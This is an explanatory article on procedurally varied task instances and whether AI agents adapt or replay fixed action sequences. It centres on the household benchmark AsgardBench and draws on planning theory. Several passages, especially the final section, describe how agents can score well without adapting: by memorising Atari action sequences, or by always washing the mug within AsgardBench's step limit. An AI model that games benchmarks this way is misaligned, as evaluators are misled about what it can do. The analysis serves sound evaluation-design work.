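# Procedurally varied task instances as a test of whether agents adapt or replay fixed action sequences

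## Why a task that always starts the same way cannot show adaptation

Procedurally varied task instances are versions of a single task that a computer program produces by changing the starting scene. Researchers use them to test whether AI agents (robots, game-playing programs, and language models that operate software or a simulated household) adjust their behaviour to what they observe. The instruction and the test of success stay the same, but the locations and condition of the objects change, so a list of actions that works in one version may fail in the next. A benchmark (a standard set of tasks for comparing systems) cannot show whether an agent adapts if every attempt begins identically and nothing is left to chance. This can be proved briefly once a few terms are defined.

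### Agents, episodes and plans

Suppose a household robot has to make coffee in a clean mug. The mug on the counter may be clean, or someone may have left it dirty. (With *AsgardBench*, Tupini, Liden and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft Research built a whole benchmark out of simulated chores like this one.)

The *agent* is the program that picks the robot's moves, and the *environment* is the kitchen it acts on. The environment's *state* is the complete set of facts about it at a given moment, including that the mug is dirty, the tap is off and the cupboard holds three plates. The agent usually gets only an *observation*, such as a camera image, which may show the stain in the mug but not the inside of the cupboard. An *action* is one step the agent can choose, such as picking up the mug, and it takes the environment to a new state. An *episode* is one complete attempt, from the reset that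 puts the kitchen into its starting state until success, failure or a time limit.

A *fixed action sequence* is a list of actions that the agent carries out in order whatever it observes, such as picking up the mug, putting it in the machine and switching the machine on. Engineers call this open-loop behaviour. A *closed-loop policy* is a rule that chooses each action from what the agent has observed so far.

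A *conditional plan* is a plan with "if" steps: pick up the mug, look inside, wash it if it is dirty, then go to the machine. The agent can work out the whole plan before the episode starts, but it must still look while carrying it out, so the plan belongs with the closed-loop policies. *Computing Contingent Plans via Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Planning* (Muise, Belle and McIlraith, 2014) illustrates such plans with a driver who crosses a city after heavy snow. The route is a chain of places with two roads joining each place to the next. Snow has blocked exactly one road of every pair, and the driver can check a road only when standing beside it. The sensible plan is to check one road, take it if it is open, and otherwise take the other. With ten links in the chain, there are 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, possible patterns of blocked roads. This plan works for all of them, whereas a fixed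 list of roads works for only one if trying a blocked road ends the trip.

### Why a recording scores as well as an agent that looks

Suppose the kitchen is *deterministic*, meaning that the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state. Then $x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k)$, where $x_k$ is the state at step $k$ and $u_k$ is the action. Suppose also that every episode begins in the same state $x_1$, with a dirty mug on the counter.

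An agent makes coffee once, observing the kitchen before each action. In state $x_1$ it chooses $u_1$, which moves the kitchen to $x_2 = f(x_1, u_1)$. It then looks again and chooses $u_2$, and so on until the coffee is ready. We can record the actions $u_1, \dots, u_K$ and play them back in the next episode without the agent. The kitchen starts in $x_1$ again, so $u_1$ takes it to $x_2$ again, and the same holds at every later step. Because the recording passes through the same states with the same actions, it gets the same score on any measure that depends on what happened in the episode. LaValle (2020), in *Open-loop control laws*, part of a textbook on planning, states the general result for control problems that one can infer the whole sequence of states from the initial state and the actions.

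The argument holds however difficult the task is, because a recording of a hundred steps replays as reliably as a recording of five. It also holds if the agent acts partly at random. The agent's score then varies between runs, but a recording of its best run scores at least as well as the agent does on average. So in this kitchen, a fixed list of actions can match any score that an observing agent can reach.

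A robot replaying a fixed list of actions can look adaptive in a recording. If the list includes washing the mug, the robot will carry a dirty mug to the sink and wash it before making coffee, even with its camera disconnected. Someone watching would naturally conclude that the robot had noticed the dirt.

Atari 2600 games were for years a leading testbed for learning agents, and in the original setup each game always started in the same state and had no element of chance. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) recounts how agents reached state-of-the-art scores by memorising a good sequence of actions and ignoring the screen. Concern about this problem also lies behind the household benchmarks. In the post introducing *AsgardBench*, Microsoft warns that an agent may succeed only because its environment is "predictable enough to script around".

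The proof assumes a single starting state and actions with predictable effects. A designer can break the second assumption by adding noise, so that actions sometimes misfire, or the first by varying the starting state. In *8.1 Motivation*, from the same textbook, LaValle writes that most physical problems need feedback because the future is unpredictable, but that a plan that responds to the current state is also useful when only the starting state is uncertain. Procedurally varied instances rely on this second kind of uncertainty.

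### One instruction, many starting scenes

A *task template* is the part of a task that stays constant. It consists of the instruction ("make coffee in a clean mug") and the test of success (there is coffee in the mug, and the mug was clean when the coffee went in). An *instance* is one version of the task with a particular starting scene. *Scene initialisation* is the step before the agent acts, when the simulator sets the objects, their states and their positions. The *generator* is the program that samples starting scenes and turns them into instances. A *seed* is the number that fixes the generator's random choices, so running the same generator with the same seed produces the same kitchen.

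A *branch* is a point where the correct next actions depend on a fact about the scene that differs between instances. In the coffee task, the branch comes when the agent is holding the mug and must go either to the sink or to the machine. Repainting the kitchen walls also creates a new instance, but it doesn't create a branch.

Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, put this into mathematics with an object called a contextual Markov decision process. Each instance has a context $c$, which may be a seed, an identification number or a list of settings. The context stays constant during an episode and changes only between episodes, and a distribution $p(c)$ gives the probability of each. For a finite set of instances, the expected score of a policy $\pi$ is then

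$$R(\pi) = \sum_c p(c)\, R(\pi, c),$$

where $R(\pi, c)$ is its expected score in the instance with context $c$. Count success as 1 and failure as 0, and keep the effects of actions deterministic. For a fixed action sequence, $R(\pi)$ is then just the total probability of the instances in which that sequence happens to work. If there is only one context, the sum has one term and the recording gets full marks. If the ten-link city has 1,024 equally likely snow patterns, the best fixed list scores about 0.1% and the one-line conditional plan scores 100%.

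The formula also shows that having a branch is not enough to expose replay if the generator rarely produces one of the versions. If the mug is dirty in only one kitchen out of twenty, replaying a recording made with a clean mug still scores 95%, assuming nothing else about the scene interferes.

A seed identifies an instance without describing it. Procgen, a suite of generated video games from OpenAI, lets researchers choose levels only by seed, so *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* (2023) calls its level generation "both uncontrollable and unobservable". Researchers cannot request a level with a given feature or tell from two seeds how their levels differ. This makes adaptation harder to test, because an evaluator who doesn't know which kitchens have the dirty mug cannot say which episodes contained the branch. Kirk and colleagues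 recommend that designers combine random generation with factors that researchers can set directly.

Kirk and colleagues point out that one could in theory treat an environment full of chance events as a deterministic one whose context is the random seed. If an evaluator always uses the same seed, and that seed also controls the chance events during the episode, a recorded action sequence will work again.

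### Three things that people call memorisation

People who complain that an agent "just memorised the benchmark" may mean any of three different things, and varied task instances test for some of them better than others.

High scores on a task that always starts the same way may mean that the agent is replaying a list of actions. Varied instances test for this, provided that they contain branches and no single list works for all of them. A replaying agent's score then falls to the share of instances that its list happens to fit, so evaluators can detect replay from the score without examining the agent.

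An agent may succeed by recalling a known test instance. It looks at the scene only long enough to recognise it, then replays the solution it stored. Because this agent does use its observations, variation alone won't detect the replay. In *8.2.1 Defining a Feedback Plan*, LaValle considers storing one action sequence for every possible initial state and objects only that this wastes memory. For a benchmark with a hundred or so published instances, memory is not an obstacle. Machado and colleagues raise a similar problem for Atari games that begin from one of several preset positions, because everything after the start remains deterministic and methods that memorise still do well.

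Developers can test for recall with *held-out instances*, which they keep out of training and tuning. In the standard Procgen procedure, an agent trains on 200 levels and is then tested on levels from the generator's full range. Researchers often report the difference in performance, $R_{\text{train}} - R_{\text{test}}$, as the generalisation gap. A large gap suggests that the agent learned particular levels. A gap of zero proves little by itself, because an agent that acts at random does equally badly on both sets.

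People who say an agent has memorised a task may also mean that it learned a rule in training that links observed states to actions, such as "if the mug looks dirty, take it to the sink". The agent has memorised the rule in a loose sense, but such a rule is a closed-loop policy, and an agent that follows it is adapting in the sense that these benchmarks are meant to measure. Varied instances should not be expected to expose this as memorisation, but they can show how widely the rule works, for example whether it still works for a mug of another colour or in a kitchen with the sink on the other side. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, separates generalising across the states of one environment from generalising across environments, and an agent can do one without the other.

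It is hard to tell from a failure alone whether an agent was replaying a fixed action sequence or responding to the screen. According to *From Chess and Atari to StarCraft and Beyond* (2020), an agent that plays the Atari game Breakout at the level of a human expert will fail completely if someone slightly changes the size or position of the paddle. A fixed sequence would fail under that change, and so would a rule that responds to the screen but depends on the paddle being exactly where it was in training. The failure shows only that the agent's competence was narrow.

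### From dungeons to kitchens

Procedural generation comes from video games, where part of the fun was that players could not rely on memorisation. *Increasing Generality in Machine Learning through Procedural Content Generation* (Risi and Togelius, 2019) names *Beneath Apple Manor* (1978) as possibly the earliest example. The influential one was *Rogue* (1980), which builds new dungeons for every game because its creators wanted to be surprised when they played it themselves. *Elite* (1984) used the technique to save space. It fitted thousands of planets into a computer with 64 kilobytes of memory by rebuilding each star system from its seed whenever the player visited. A benchmark can recreate a kitchen from a seed in the same way.

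Researchers were slower to accept the case for variation in evaluation. In 2011 Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues argued in *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* that learning agents should be tested on environments sampled from a distribution. Their example of the problem with a fixed task is Mountain Car, a small control problem that the field had used for years. An agent with the known best policy built in from the start will beat every agent that has to learn. They contrast this with a helicopter task from the field's competitions, in which each trial has a different, unknown wind, so the agent has to adjust in flight.

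Atari games became a standard benchmark despite their fixed levels. Benchmarks with generated levels followed in the late 2010s, including the platform game CoinRun and the 3D Obstacle Tower. Meanwhile, robotics researchers varied their simulators for training. OpenAI taught a robot hand to handle a Rubik's cube in simulation, starting with a 5.7 cm cube and widening the range of sizes to between 5.47 and 6.13 cm as the hand improved. *Megaverse* (Petrenko, Wijmans and colleagues, 2021) offered eight 3D tasks that sample a new layout and new starting positions in every episode. *DiscoGen* (2026) extended the idea to machine-learning research, with generated tasks in which an agent has to discover algorithms.

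AI2-THOR, a simulator of furnished rooms, appeared in 2017, and ProcTHOR extended it with procedural generation in 2022. Tupini and colleagues object that ProcTHOR adds visual variety but still emphasizes navigation and the mechanics of interaction. A robot in a ProcTHOR house has to find its way to a different sink each time, but it may never have to decide whether a mug needs washing.

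## How scene initialisation creates branches in a task

For AsgardBench, Tupini and colleagues wrote a generator that sets both the condition and position of objects in AI2-THOR's kitchens, bathrooms and living rooms. Whether a change to the scene creates a branch depends partly on the commands available to the agent.

In AsgardBench, a command names an action and a type of object, such as PICKUP Mug. The twelve actions are find, pick up, put, open, close, toggle on, toggle off, clean, slice, spray, empty and drink. FIND takes the agent directly to the named object and turns the camera towards it, so the agent never has to walk or search. If the object is in a closed container, the agent ends up in front of the container. PUT places the object the agent is holding. If the first cabinet is full, the simulator tries the others and opens them as necessary. The agent can hold only one object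 at a time.

### The generator step by step

Tupini and colleagues call each instance a "plan", though it mainly describes a starting scene. It records the room, the position of each object, conditions such as a dirty plate, and the goals. The generator loops over the task types, then the rooms that suit each task, then a list of variations such as "clean", "dirty plate" and "dirty pan". Because the variations have names, the designers know which instances contain a dirty plate, whereas researchers who pick Procgen levels by seed don't have this kind of information. However, the designers' benchmark contains only the variations that somebody thought to list.

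For each combination, the generator first initialises the room with a random seed. AI2-THOR's shuffle command tries to move every object the agent could pick up to a plausible place. Ai2, the research institute that develops the simulator, warns in its *domain randomization* documentation that a seed recreates a layout only if the user resets the room first, because the result depends on where everything was before the shuffle. Some objects don't move if the room has too little free space, so two seeds can leave the mug in the same place. A saved list of positions, like the one in each AsgardBench instance, is a more reliable record of a layout than a seed.

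The generator then removes duplicates, keeping one object of each type, because a command such as PICKUP Vase would be ambiguous in a room with three vases. This also strengthens the test, because a person who finds a dirty mug will often take a clean one instead, but an agent with only one mug in the kitchen has to wash it. The drawback is that AsgardBench cannot show whether an agent would think of using another mug.

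Tupini and colleagues next remove faulty objects and rooms. Some objects in AI2-THOR fall through surfaces. In some kitchens, objects appear below the floor, or an invisible mesh stops the agent from putting things down. For such reasons, they exclude at least three of the 30 kitchens Ai2 lists. They also remove the pepper shaker, which looks almost the same as the salt shaker from most angles. Otherwise, an evaluator might blame an agent's planning for a failure caused by a defect in the simulator.

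The generator places task-relevant objects on visible surfaces, never inside a closed drawer or fridge, because an agent that works from images needs visible evidence to respond to. For the same reason, Tupini and colleagues keep silverware out of the sink, where a deep basin can hide a fork from the camera. The tap in AsgardBench will not run while a utensil is in the sink, so a hidden fork would change the required actions without any visible sign. During the episode, the benchmark also nudges slices of bread apart, because AI2-THOR leaves them looking almost like an uncut loaf. Keeping everything in view makes the test fairer, but it removes a common kind of branch, such as having to open a cupboard when the mug starts inside it.

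The generator applies the variation last, for instance by making the plate dirty. AI2-THOR has commands that do this directly. Ai2's *object state changes* describes one that makes an object look dirty and another that fills it with coffee, wine or water. This order makes sense because moving an object can undo its condition. According to Ai2's guide to object types, a mug loses its coffee if it tips past 90 degrees, and a dirty bowl becomes clean if it passes under a running tap. The simulator treats an object as either dirty or clean, so AsgardBench has no slightly dirty plates that an agent could reasonably be unsure about.

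Finally, a solver attempts the task. Tupini and colleagues use a deterministic state machine, a program that follows fixed rules from one stage of the task to the next. It has complete information about the scene, works out where the agent can stand, and checks details such as whether a slice fits in a bowl. The generator saves the instance only if the solver completes the task.

This check guarantees that every instance has at least one solution, but not that an agent could find one from the images. The solver does not use images to determine whether a plate is dirty, so a scene could pass even if the dirt is impossible to see. The published procedure also does not compare solutions, so two instances that pass may still need the same actions.

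A solver check can also reject scenes that a person could handle. *ALFRED* (Shridhar, Han and colleagues, 2019), an earlier household benchmark on the same simulator, likewise used a planner with full knowledge of the scene. According to *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022), ALFRED's designers rejected a starting scene if the planner could not solve the task. The designers of TEACh, a collection of more than 3,000 dialogues in which one person guides another through simulated chores, rejected a scene only if a human could not solve it, so TEACh kept edge cases that ALFRED excluded. In a later challenge based on TEACh, rule-based planning agents succeeded in only about 24% of episodes, and most of their failures came from awkward cases in planning. That challenge also required the agents to communicate, so the comparison is loose. Still, a solver check probably discards some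 of the kitchens in which an agent would most need to adapt.

The solver also affects scoring, because the length of its solution sets the agent's step limit. In AsgardBench, the limit is 1.5 times the length of the solver's solution, with a minimum of 15 steps. It rises to twice the solution's length, with a minimum of 20 steps, if the agent is still completing subgoals or using objects it hasn't touched recently. A solution longer than necessary would give every agent more room for mistakes.

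### The 108 instances

The generator can produce hundreds of instances for a single task type. Tupini and colleagues selected 108 and fixed them before testing any model, so that every model is tested on the same scenes. However, a fixed public set is easier to overfit. The 108 instances cover twelve task types, and the three putting-away tasks share a row in the table.

| Task | Instances | Variation in the objects' condition |
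|---|---:|---|
| Drink coffee from a mug, then wash and store it | 9 | Mug clean or dirty; mug empty or full of coffee |
| Microwave a potato and serve it in a bowl | 6 | Bowl clean or dirty |
| Cook an egg and serve it on a plate | 12 | Pan and plate clean or dirty |
| Make toast and serve it on a plate | 6 | Plate clean or dirty |
| Fry a potato slice and serve it on a plate | 12 | Some or all items clean or dirty |
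| Put away food, dishes or silverware | 3, 15 and 3 | Which items are dirty |
| Slice a lettuce, apple or tomato and put a piece in a dish or pan | 27 | Which dishes are dirty |
| Clear the dining table and set out coffee and toast | 9 | Mug clean or dirty; mug empty or full of coffee |
| Clean the mirror | 3 | None listed |
| Turn on the television | 3 | None listed |

The generator also randomises object positions for every task, including what is in the sink in kitchen scenes. The variety is still narrower than twelve task types might suggest. Nearly all the listed variation concerns dirt, so much of AsgardBench tests whether an agent notices when dishes need washing.

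The goals require a plate that starts dirty to be clean at the end, so an agent that makes the toast correctly but serves it on a dirty plate fails. Every kitchen task also requires the agent to leave the fridge and microwave closed and the tap, toaster, stove and coffee machine off. These requirements are the same in every kitchen, so they add actions but no branches, and a fixed action sequence can include steps such as turning off the tap.

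The mirror and television tasks require little adaptation. The agent needs the remote control to turn on the television, so the task takes four commands: FIND RemoteControl, PICKUP RemoteControl, FIND Television, TOGGLE_ON Television. This matches Tupini and colleagues' statement that their easiest tasks take four steps. To clean the mirror, the agent sprays it, puts down the bottle, picks up a cloth and wipes. The same commands should work wherever the bottle and cloth start, if the bathroom has the same type of surface to put the bottle on. The two tasks make up six of the 108 instances (5.6%), so they could inflate a replaying agent's score only slightly.

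### One mug and its action lists

The coffee task has more ways to begin than most of the others. To succeed, the agent must drink the coffee and leave the mug clean and in a cabinet. The rules and sample plans that Tupini and colleagues publish are detailed enough to write out the commands in blocks:

- *Fetch* (2 commands): FIND Mug, PICKUP Mug.
- *Brew* (6): FIND CoffeeMachine, PUT CoffeeMachine, TOGGLE_ON CoffeeMachine, TOGGLE_OFF CoffeeMachine, FIND Mug, PICKUP Mug.
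- *Drink* (1): DRINK Mug.
- *Wash* (8): FIND SinkBasin, PUT SinkBasin, FIND DishSponge, PICKUP DishSponge, FIND SinkBasin, TOGGLE_ON Faucet, CLEAN Mug, TOGGLE_OFF Faucet.
- *Retrieve* (4): FIND CounterTop, PUT CounterTop, FIND Mug, PICKUP Mug.
- *Store* (9): FIND CounterTop, PUT CounterTop, FIND Cabinet, OPEN Cabinet, FIND Mug, PICKUP Mug, FIND Cabinet, PUT Cabinet, CLOSE Cabinet.

The agent needs the retrieve block because it is holding the sponge after washing and has to put it down before picking up the mug. It's an easy step to forget. In a sample prompt in the paper, a model's plan goes straight from turning off the tap to picking up the mug, with the sponge still in the agent's hand.

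If nothing is blocking the sink, the starting condition of the mug leads to these lists:

| Mug at the start | Order of the blocks | Commands |
|---|---|---:|
| Clean and empty | Fetch, brew, drink, wash, store | 26 |
| Dirty and empty | Fetch, wash, retrieve, brew, drink, wash, store | 38 |
| Clean and full of coffee | Fetch, drink, wash, store | 20 |
| Dirty and full of coffee | Fetch, drink, wash, store | 20 |

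All the lists begin with FIND Mug and PICKUP Mug, then diverge. The third command is FIND CoffeeMachine if the mug is clean and empty, FIND SinkBasin if it is dirty and empty, and DRINK Mug if it already contains coffee. The agent cannot tell from the instruction alone which command to choose.

The last row is odd because the published rules require a clean container before the agent puts anything in it, but don't forbid drinking from a dirty mug. If the mug is full, the agent can drink first and wash it afterwards, as it would have done anyway. Dirt therefore creates a branch only when the mug is empty. The task table lists dirt and coffee as separate variations, so a dirty mug full of coffee may not occur among the nine instances.

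These are direct solutions, and the exact number of commands could differ by one or two in the simulator. A list of commands with unnecessary steps, such as washing every mug before brewing, might work for more than one starting condition.

The contents of the sink can change the list again. The tap runs if the sink is empty or holds only dishes and cookware, but not if it holds food or utensils. The prompt also advises the agent to leave only the item it wants to wash in the sink. In one example from Tupini and colleagues, the agent arrives at the sink with a dirty mug and finds a wine bottle and a potato there. It puts the mug on the counter, moves the bottle and the potato, and can then fetch the mug and start washing. The detour takes about ten commands.

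Every version of the coffee task ends with washing the mug, so a potato in the sink always matters at some point. The agent has to deal with the potato before making coffee if the mug is dirty and empty, but can leave it until after drinking if the mug is clean. In the toast task, the potato matters only if the plate is dirty, because otherwise the agent has no reason to use the tap. The same fact about a scene can therefore create a branch in one instance of a task and be irrelevant in another.

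Tupini and colleagues' project page has a tree diagram of 92 instances of a similar instruction to prepare coffee. The tree branches according to the condition of the mug, the layout of the room and the obstacles. The nine coffee instances in the test set are a small sample of what the generator can make.

### What each kind of variation changes

Tupini and colleagues write that a single task type can produce hundreds of instances, "each requiring a different sequence of actions", but their rules suggest that this is too strong. FIND locates an object by name, so FIND Mug followed by PICKUP Mug works whether the mug is beside the toaster or on the dining table. Moving the mug changes the images the agent receives, but usually not the high-level plan. Tupini and colleagues do not draw this conclusion; it is inferred from the paper's rules and sample prompt, and the benchmark's code could contain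 exceptions.

Under the rules, an object's position sometimes changes what the agent can do or what it still has to do. Moving a mug 30 centimetres along the counter has no such effect, but moving a potato from the counter into the sink can add several commands. An agent cannot slice a tomato on a low shelf, so it has to move the tomato first. When the task is to clear the dining table, the objects on the table determine what the agent has to remove.

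It therefore helps to sort variations by what they change. Some change the *required actions*. If the plate for the toast starts out dirty, for example, the agent has to wash it first. Others change only the *movements*, only a *parameter* such as a name, or only the *appearance* of the scene.

Moving an object changes the required commands only if the commands are detailed enough to depend on its position. In ALFRED, five of the agent's 13 actions move it or turn its camera, one small step at a time. For each of 2,685 combinations of task, objects and room, Shridhar and colleagues generated three demonstrations, starting the agent and the objects in random places. If a potato moves from one end of the kitchen to the other, the agent needs different steps and turns to reach it, and an action sequence recorded before the move will probably fail. The procedure for heating the potato and putting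 it on the counter stays the same. An AsgardBench agent would use FIND Potato wherever the potato was and could replay the same list of commands.

The same change in a scene can make a replayed action sequence fail in ALFRED but make no difference in AsgardBench. In ALFRED, as in ProcTHOR's houses, the agent may have to adapt its route without having to decide what needs doing. For example, the agent learns from the ALFRED instruction "Rinse off a mug and place it in the coffee maker" that the mug needs washing, whereas in AsgardBench it has to find this out by observing the mug.

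*Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (Suh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that carry out recurring computer tasks. It uses two kinds of task variant, with 40 families of parameter variants and 35 of initial-state variants. Parameter variants keep the starting state and change a value in the instruction, such as a date, a count or a file name. Initial-state variants keep the instruction and change the starting state. For example, the document may be closed, a dialog box may block the window, or the output file may already contain old data. An AI agent sets up these starting states by following written directions, and a validator rejects any variant that changes the goal of the task.

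The difference matters because the instruction contains the new parameter, so a program doesn't need to read the screen to learn it. A program that books a flight for Tuesday can book one for Friday if its author replaces the date with a variable. A count can also be a variable, making the program repeat a step five times instead of three. But if a dialog box appears only sometimes, the program has to check for it. One of the programs that Suh and colleagues describe clicks "Reload" only if the menu shows that option. In the terms of these benchmarks, the program that checks the menu is a closed-loop policy, while the flight program is a fixed action sequence with a variable for the date.

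AsgardBench also has parameterised tasks. Its tasks of putting things away and slicing food have blanks in their instructions, and they account for 48 of the 108 instances. The slicing task alone allows twelve combinations of food and container. If the container is clean, an agent can put an apple slice on a plate or a tomato slice in a bowl with much the same commands and different nouns. A text-only agent can handle this variety in the instructions, but an agent has to see whether the plate or bowl is dirty.

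Appearance is the simplest thing to vary. AI2-THOR can replace the materials in a room, keeping to sensible ones so that an apple doesn't get an orange's skin, and it can change the colour and brightness of the lights. Ai2 also describes a setting that gives every object a random colour, which looks much less realistic. Since these settings leave objects where they are, a fixed list of actions that worked before should still work. However, they can make it harder for an agent to choose the right branch. In a dim kitchen, for example, the agent must still wash a dirty mug but may overlook the stain.

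Evaluators can separate these effects by changing one thing at a time. *Mind2Act World* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for a simulated two-armed robot, runs each of 30 tasks at three levels of difficulty in a Clean and a Random scene, for a total of 180 configurations. The two scenes share an instance but differ in clutter, materials and lighting. If a robot succeeds in the Clean scene and repeatedly fails in the Random one, the task itself is unlikely to be the reason. The separation isn't perfect, because clutter can also block the robot's arms and change its movements.

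Megaverse is at the other extreme. Petrenko and colleagues randomise the task parameters and surface materials along with the layout and starting positions. This gives a practically endless supply of instances, which is useful for training, but it is hard to tell which change caused an agent to fail. AsgardBench is in between. Its designers know which instances have a dirty plate, but object positions also vary, so an agent's failure with a dirty plate could come from the dirt or from a cluttered view of the counter.

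## When a branch can be passed without adapting

Clean and dirty mugs call for different commands, but an agent may pass in both cases with a single fixed list. If it washes every mug it picks up, it never needs to check whether the mug is dirty. How much a branch tests therefore depends on the highest score an agent could get without looking at all, or after looking only once.

### The best scores with and without looking

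Let $p(s)$ be the probability of starting state $s$. For a fixed action sequence $a$, let $W(a)$ be the set of starting states from which $a$ succeeds within the step limit. The best score that any fixed sequence can reach is

$$F = \max_a \sum_{s \in W(a)} p(s).$$

An agent that picks among several lists at random cannot beat $F$, because its expected score is an average of theirs.

A *one-look policy* looks at the starting scene once, picks a sequence and then carries it out without observing anything more. Let $S_o$ be the set of starting states that give the same first observation $o$, such as all the kitchens whose first image shows a dirty mug. The best one-look policy chooses, for each $o$, the list that succeeds most often in those kitchens:

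$$L = \sum_o \max_a \sum_{s \in W(a) \cap S_o} p(s).$$

Finally, $C$ is the best score of any closed-loop policy, which may use everything it has observed so far.

A one-look policy can pick the same list regardless of what it observes, so $F \le L$. A closed-loop policy can ignore every observation after the first, so $L \le C$. The difference $C - F$ is the part of the score that requires observation, and $C - L$ is the part that requires observation after the start.

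Suppose a generator makes the mug clean or dirty and the sink clear or blocked, with all four combinations equally likely and each needing its own list. The first image shows the mug but not the sink. A fixed list fits one kitchen in four, so $F$ is 25%. A one-look policy can match its list to the mug but has to guess about the sink, so $L$ is 50%. If an agent can see the sink on arrival and still change course, $C$ is 100%.

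These numbers describe the task and hold for any agent. If an agent scores 60% over many such kitchens, it must have used something it saw after the start, because no one-look policy can average more than 50%. An agent that scores 20% may be replaying a list of actions, or it may be looking carefully and misreading the images.

### Conformant and contingent plans

Planning researchers studied the same problem in the 1990s. Smith and Weld (1998), in *Conformant Graphplan*, distinguish two ways of planning when the starting state is uncertain. In contingency planning, the agent chooses between branches based on what it senses during execution. In *conformant planning*, it follows a fixed sequence of actions that succeeds from every possible starting state. Their example is a work surface that may or may not be clean. If checking is difficult and cleaning is easy, the sensible plan is to clean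 the surface without checking.

*Compiling Uncertainty Away in Conformant Planning Problems with Bounded Width* (2014) defines a conformant plan as an action sequence that solves the ordinary planning problem for every possible initial state. So $F$ equals 100% exactly when a conformant plan exists that fits the step limit. Otherwise, finding $F$ means searching for the action sequence with the highest probability of success. *Engineering a Conformant Probabilistic Planner* (2011) describes a program that does this kind of search and competed in the "blind track" of an international planning competition.

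*Planning for Contingencies* defines a contingency plan as one containing actions that the agent may or may not carry out, depending on the circumstances at the time. *Causal Belief Decomposition for Planning with Sensing* (2019) describes the mathematical model for such plans as the conformant model plus a sensor model, which is a function that gives the observation for each state and action. $C$ therefore depends on the sensors as well as the task. For example, giving a robot a better camera can raise $C$ but does not change $F$.

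A standard puzzle shows how small changes to a task affect these scores. Goldman and Boddy (1996), in *Expressive Planning and Explicit Knowledge*, consider two packages that look alike, one of which contains a bomb. Putting the bomb in a toilet disarms it. If both packages fit, the agent can immerse both without learning which contains the bomb. If only one fits, but the agent has a bomb detector, it needs a conditional plan in which it finds the bomb and then immerses that package. Smith and Weld add a version without a detector, in which immersing one package clogs the toilet. In that version, neither a conditional nor an unconditional plan can guarantee success.

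The table gives the best scores for these versions, assuming the bomb is equally likely to be in either package. It also includes the kitchen above and the snowy city with its ten pairs of roads, where the driver's first look reveals only the first pair.

| Task | $F$ | $L$ | $C$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Two packages, both fit | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One package fits, with a detector | 50% | 50% | 100% |
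| The toilet clogs, no detector | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Mug and sink, four equal combinations | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| City with ten pairs of roads | 0.1% | 0.2% | 100% |

Fixed lists do badly on the version with the clogged toilet, but an agent with perfect judgement would do no better, because there is nothing useful to observe. Benchmark designers can therefore treat a low $F$ as evidence that a task rewards observation only if $C$ is high.

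Whether a conformant plan exists can also depend on what happens when the agent tries something impossible. *Answer Set Planning* (2022) describes a security robot that must make sure a window is locked at night. The window is either closed or locked, and flipping the lock switches it between the two. The survey concludes that no fixed list of actions works and that the robot has to check the window. This is right under the usual convention in planning that a plan fails if it calls for an impossible action, whatever actions follow. Goldman and Boddy build this convention into their formal language.

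If impossible actions had no effect, however, the robot could push the window up, flip the lock, push the window down and flip the lock again. These four actions would work from both starting states without any checking. A closed but unlocked window would open, stay open during the first flip, close, and then lock. A locked window would stay shut during the first push, unlock at the first flip, stay closed, and then lock. AsgardBench also continues after an impossible command, which it records as a failure, and ends the episode only after ten such commands in a row, so a fixed list for AsgardBench can include commands that work in only some kitchens.

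### The adaptivity gap

Researchers in stochastic optimisation, the study of decisions with uncertain outcomes, compare adaptive and fixed solutions as a ratio. *Approximating the Stochastic Knapsack Problem* (Dean, Goemans and Vondrák, 2008) studies how to pack items of known value but uncertain size into a knapsack with a capacity of 1. The packer learns an item's size only by putting it in, and packing ends when an item overflows the knapsack.

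One of their examples has three items, each worth 1. The first has size 0.2 or 0.6, with equal probability. The second always has size 0.8, and the third has size 0.4 or 0.9, again with equal probability. The best fixed order is to pack them as listed, which earns 1.5 on average, because the first item always fits and the second fits only if the first was small. An adaptive packer starts with the same item and then checks its size. If it was small, the packer adds the 0.8 item, which fits exactly. If it was large, the packer tries the third item instead, which fits half the time. This earns 1.75 on average, 7/6 as much as the fixed order.

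Dean and colleagues call the largest such ratio over all instances of a problem its *adaptivity gap*, and proved that it is at most 4 for this knapsack problem. The gap can never be less than 1 because, as *Maximizing Stochastic Monotone Submodular Functions* (2009) points out, fixed solutions are a special case of adaptive ones. The same paper treats a gap close to 1 as an advantage, since people can then use a simple fixed solution and lose little. But if $C/F$ is close to 1 in a benchmark, replaying a list works almost as well as observing, so the benchmark hardly tests adaptation.

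The maximum gap varies from one problem to another. *Adaptive Submodularity* (2010) cites a problem in which the best fixed solution is worse than the best adaptive one by at most a constant factor, and proves that in another the gap grows almost in proportion to the number of items. In the snowy city, $C/F$ doubles with every link and reaches 1,024 after ten. But the adaptivity gap is a worst case over all instances of a problem, whereas a benchmark uses one distribution of them, so a designer can pick a type of task with a large gap and still generate instances that one fixed list of actions solves.

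An agent may also need only a few observations. *Optimal Limited Contingency Planning* (2012) looks for the best plan with at most $k$ branch points. In *Stochastic Knapsack*, Barak and Talgam-Cohen (2026) study how much a limited number of observations helps when overflowing the knapsack forfeits everything packed so far. They prove that a single observation can multiply the expected value by up to $1 + \ln 2$, or about 1.69.

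Their packer chooses when to look, and would learn nothing by looking at the start, when the knapsack is still empty. Timing also matters in the kitchen, where an agent that carries the mug to the sink before looking sees both together. That one look is enough for full marks if the step limit allows the trip. So a large $C - L$ shows that an agent must look at some point after the start, but it may not need to keep looking.

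### Always washing the mug

Tupini and colleagues say they designed AsgardBench's variations with the aim of "ensuring that interactive plan adaptation is necessary for success". One way to check this is to see whether an agent could pass by washing everything, but they do not report such a test. The counts below are inferred from their published rules and sample plans, not measured in the simulator, and could be off by a command or two.

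In the coffee task with an empty mug and a clear sink, the direct solution takes 26 commands if the mug is clean and 38 if it is dirty. If an agent always uses the longer list, its first wash is unnecessary but harmless when the mug is clean. Even if the simulator refuses to clean a mug that is already clean, the agent loses only one step.

AsgardBench's step limit allows this waste. The soft limit, 1.5 times the length of the solver's solution, is 39 commands here, and the list has 38. In kitchens with an empty mug and a clear sink, an agent can therefore pass without checking whether the mug is dirty.

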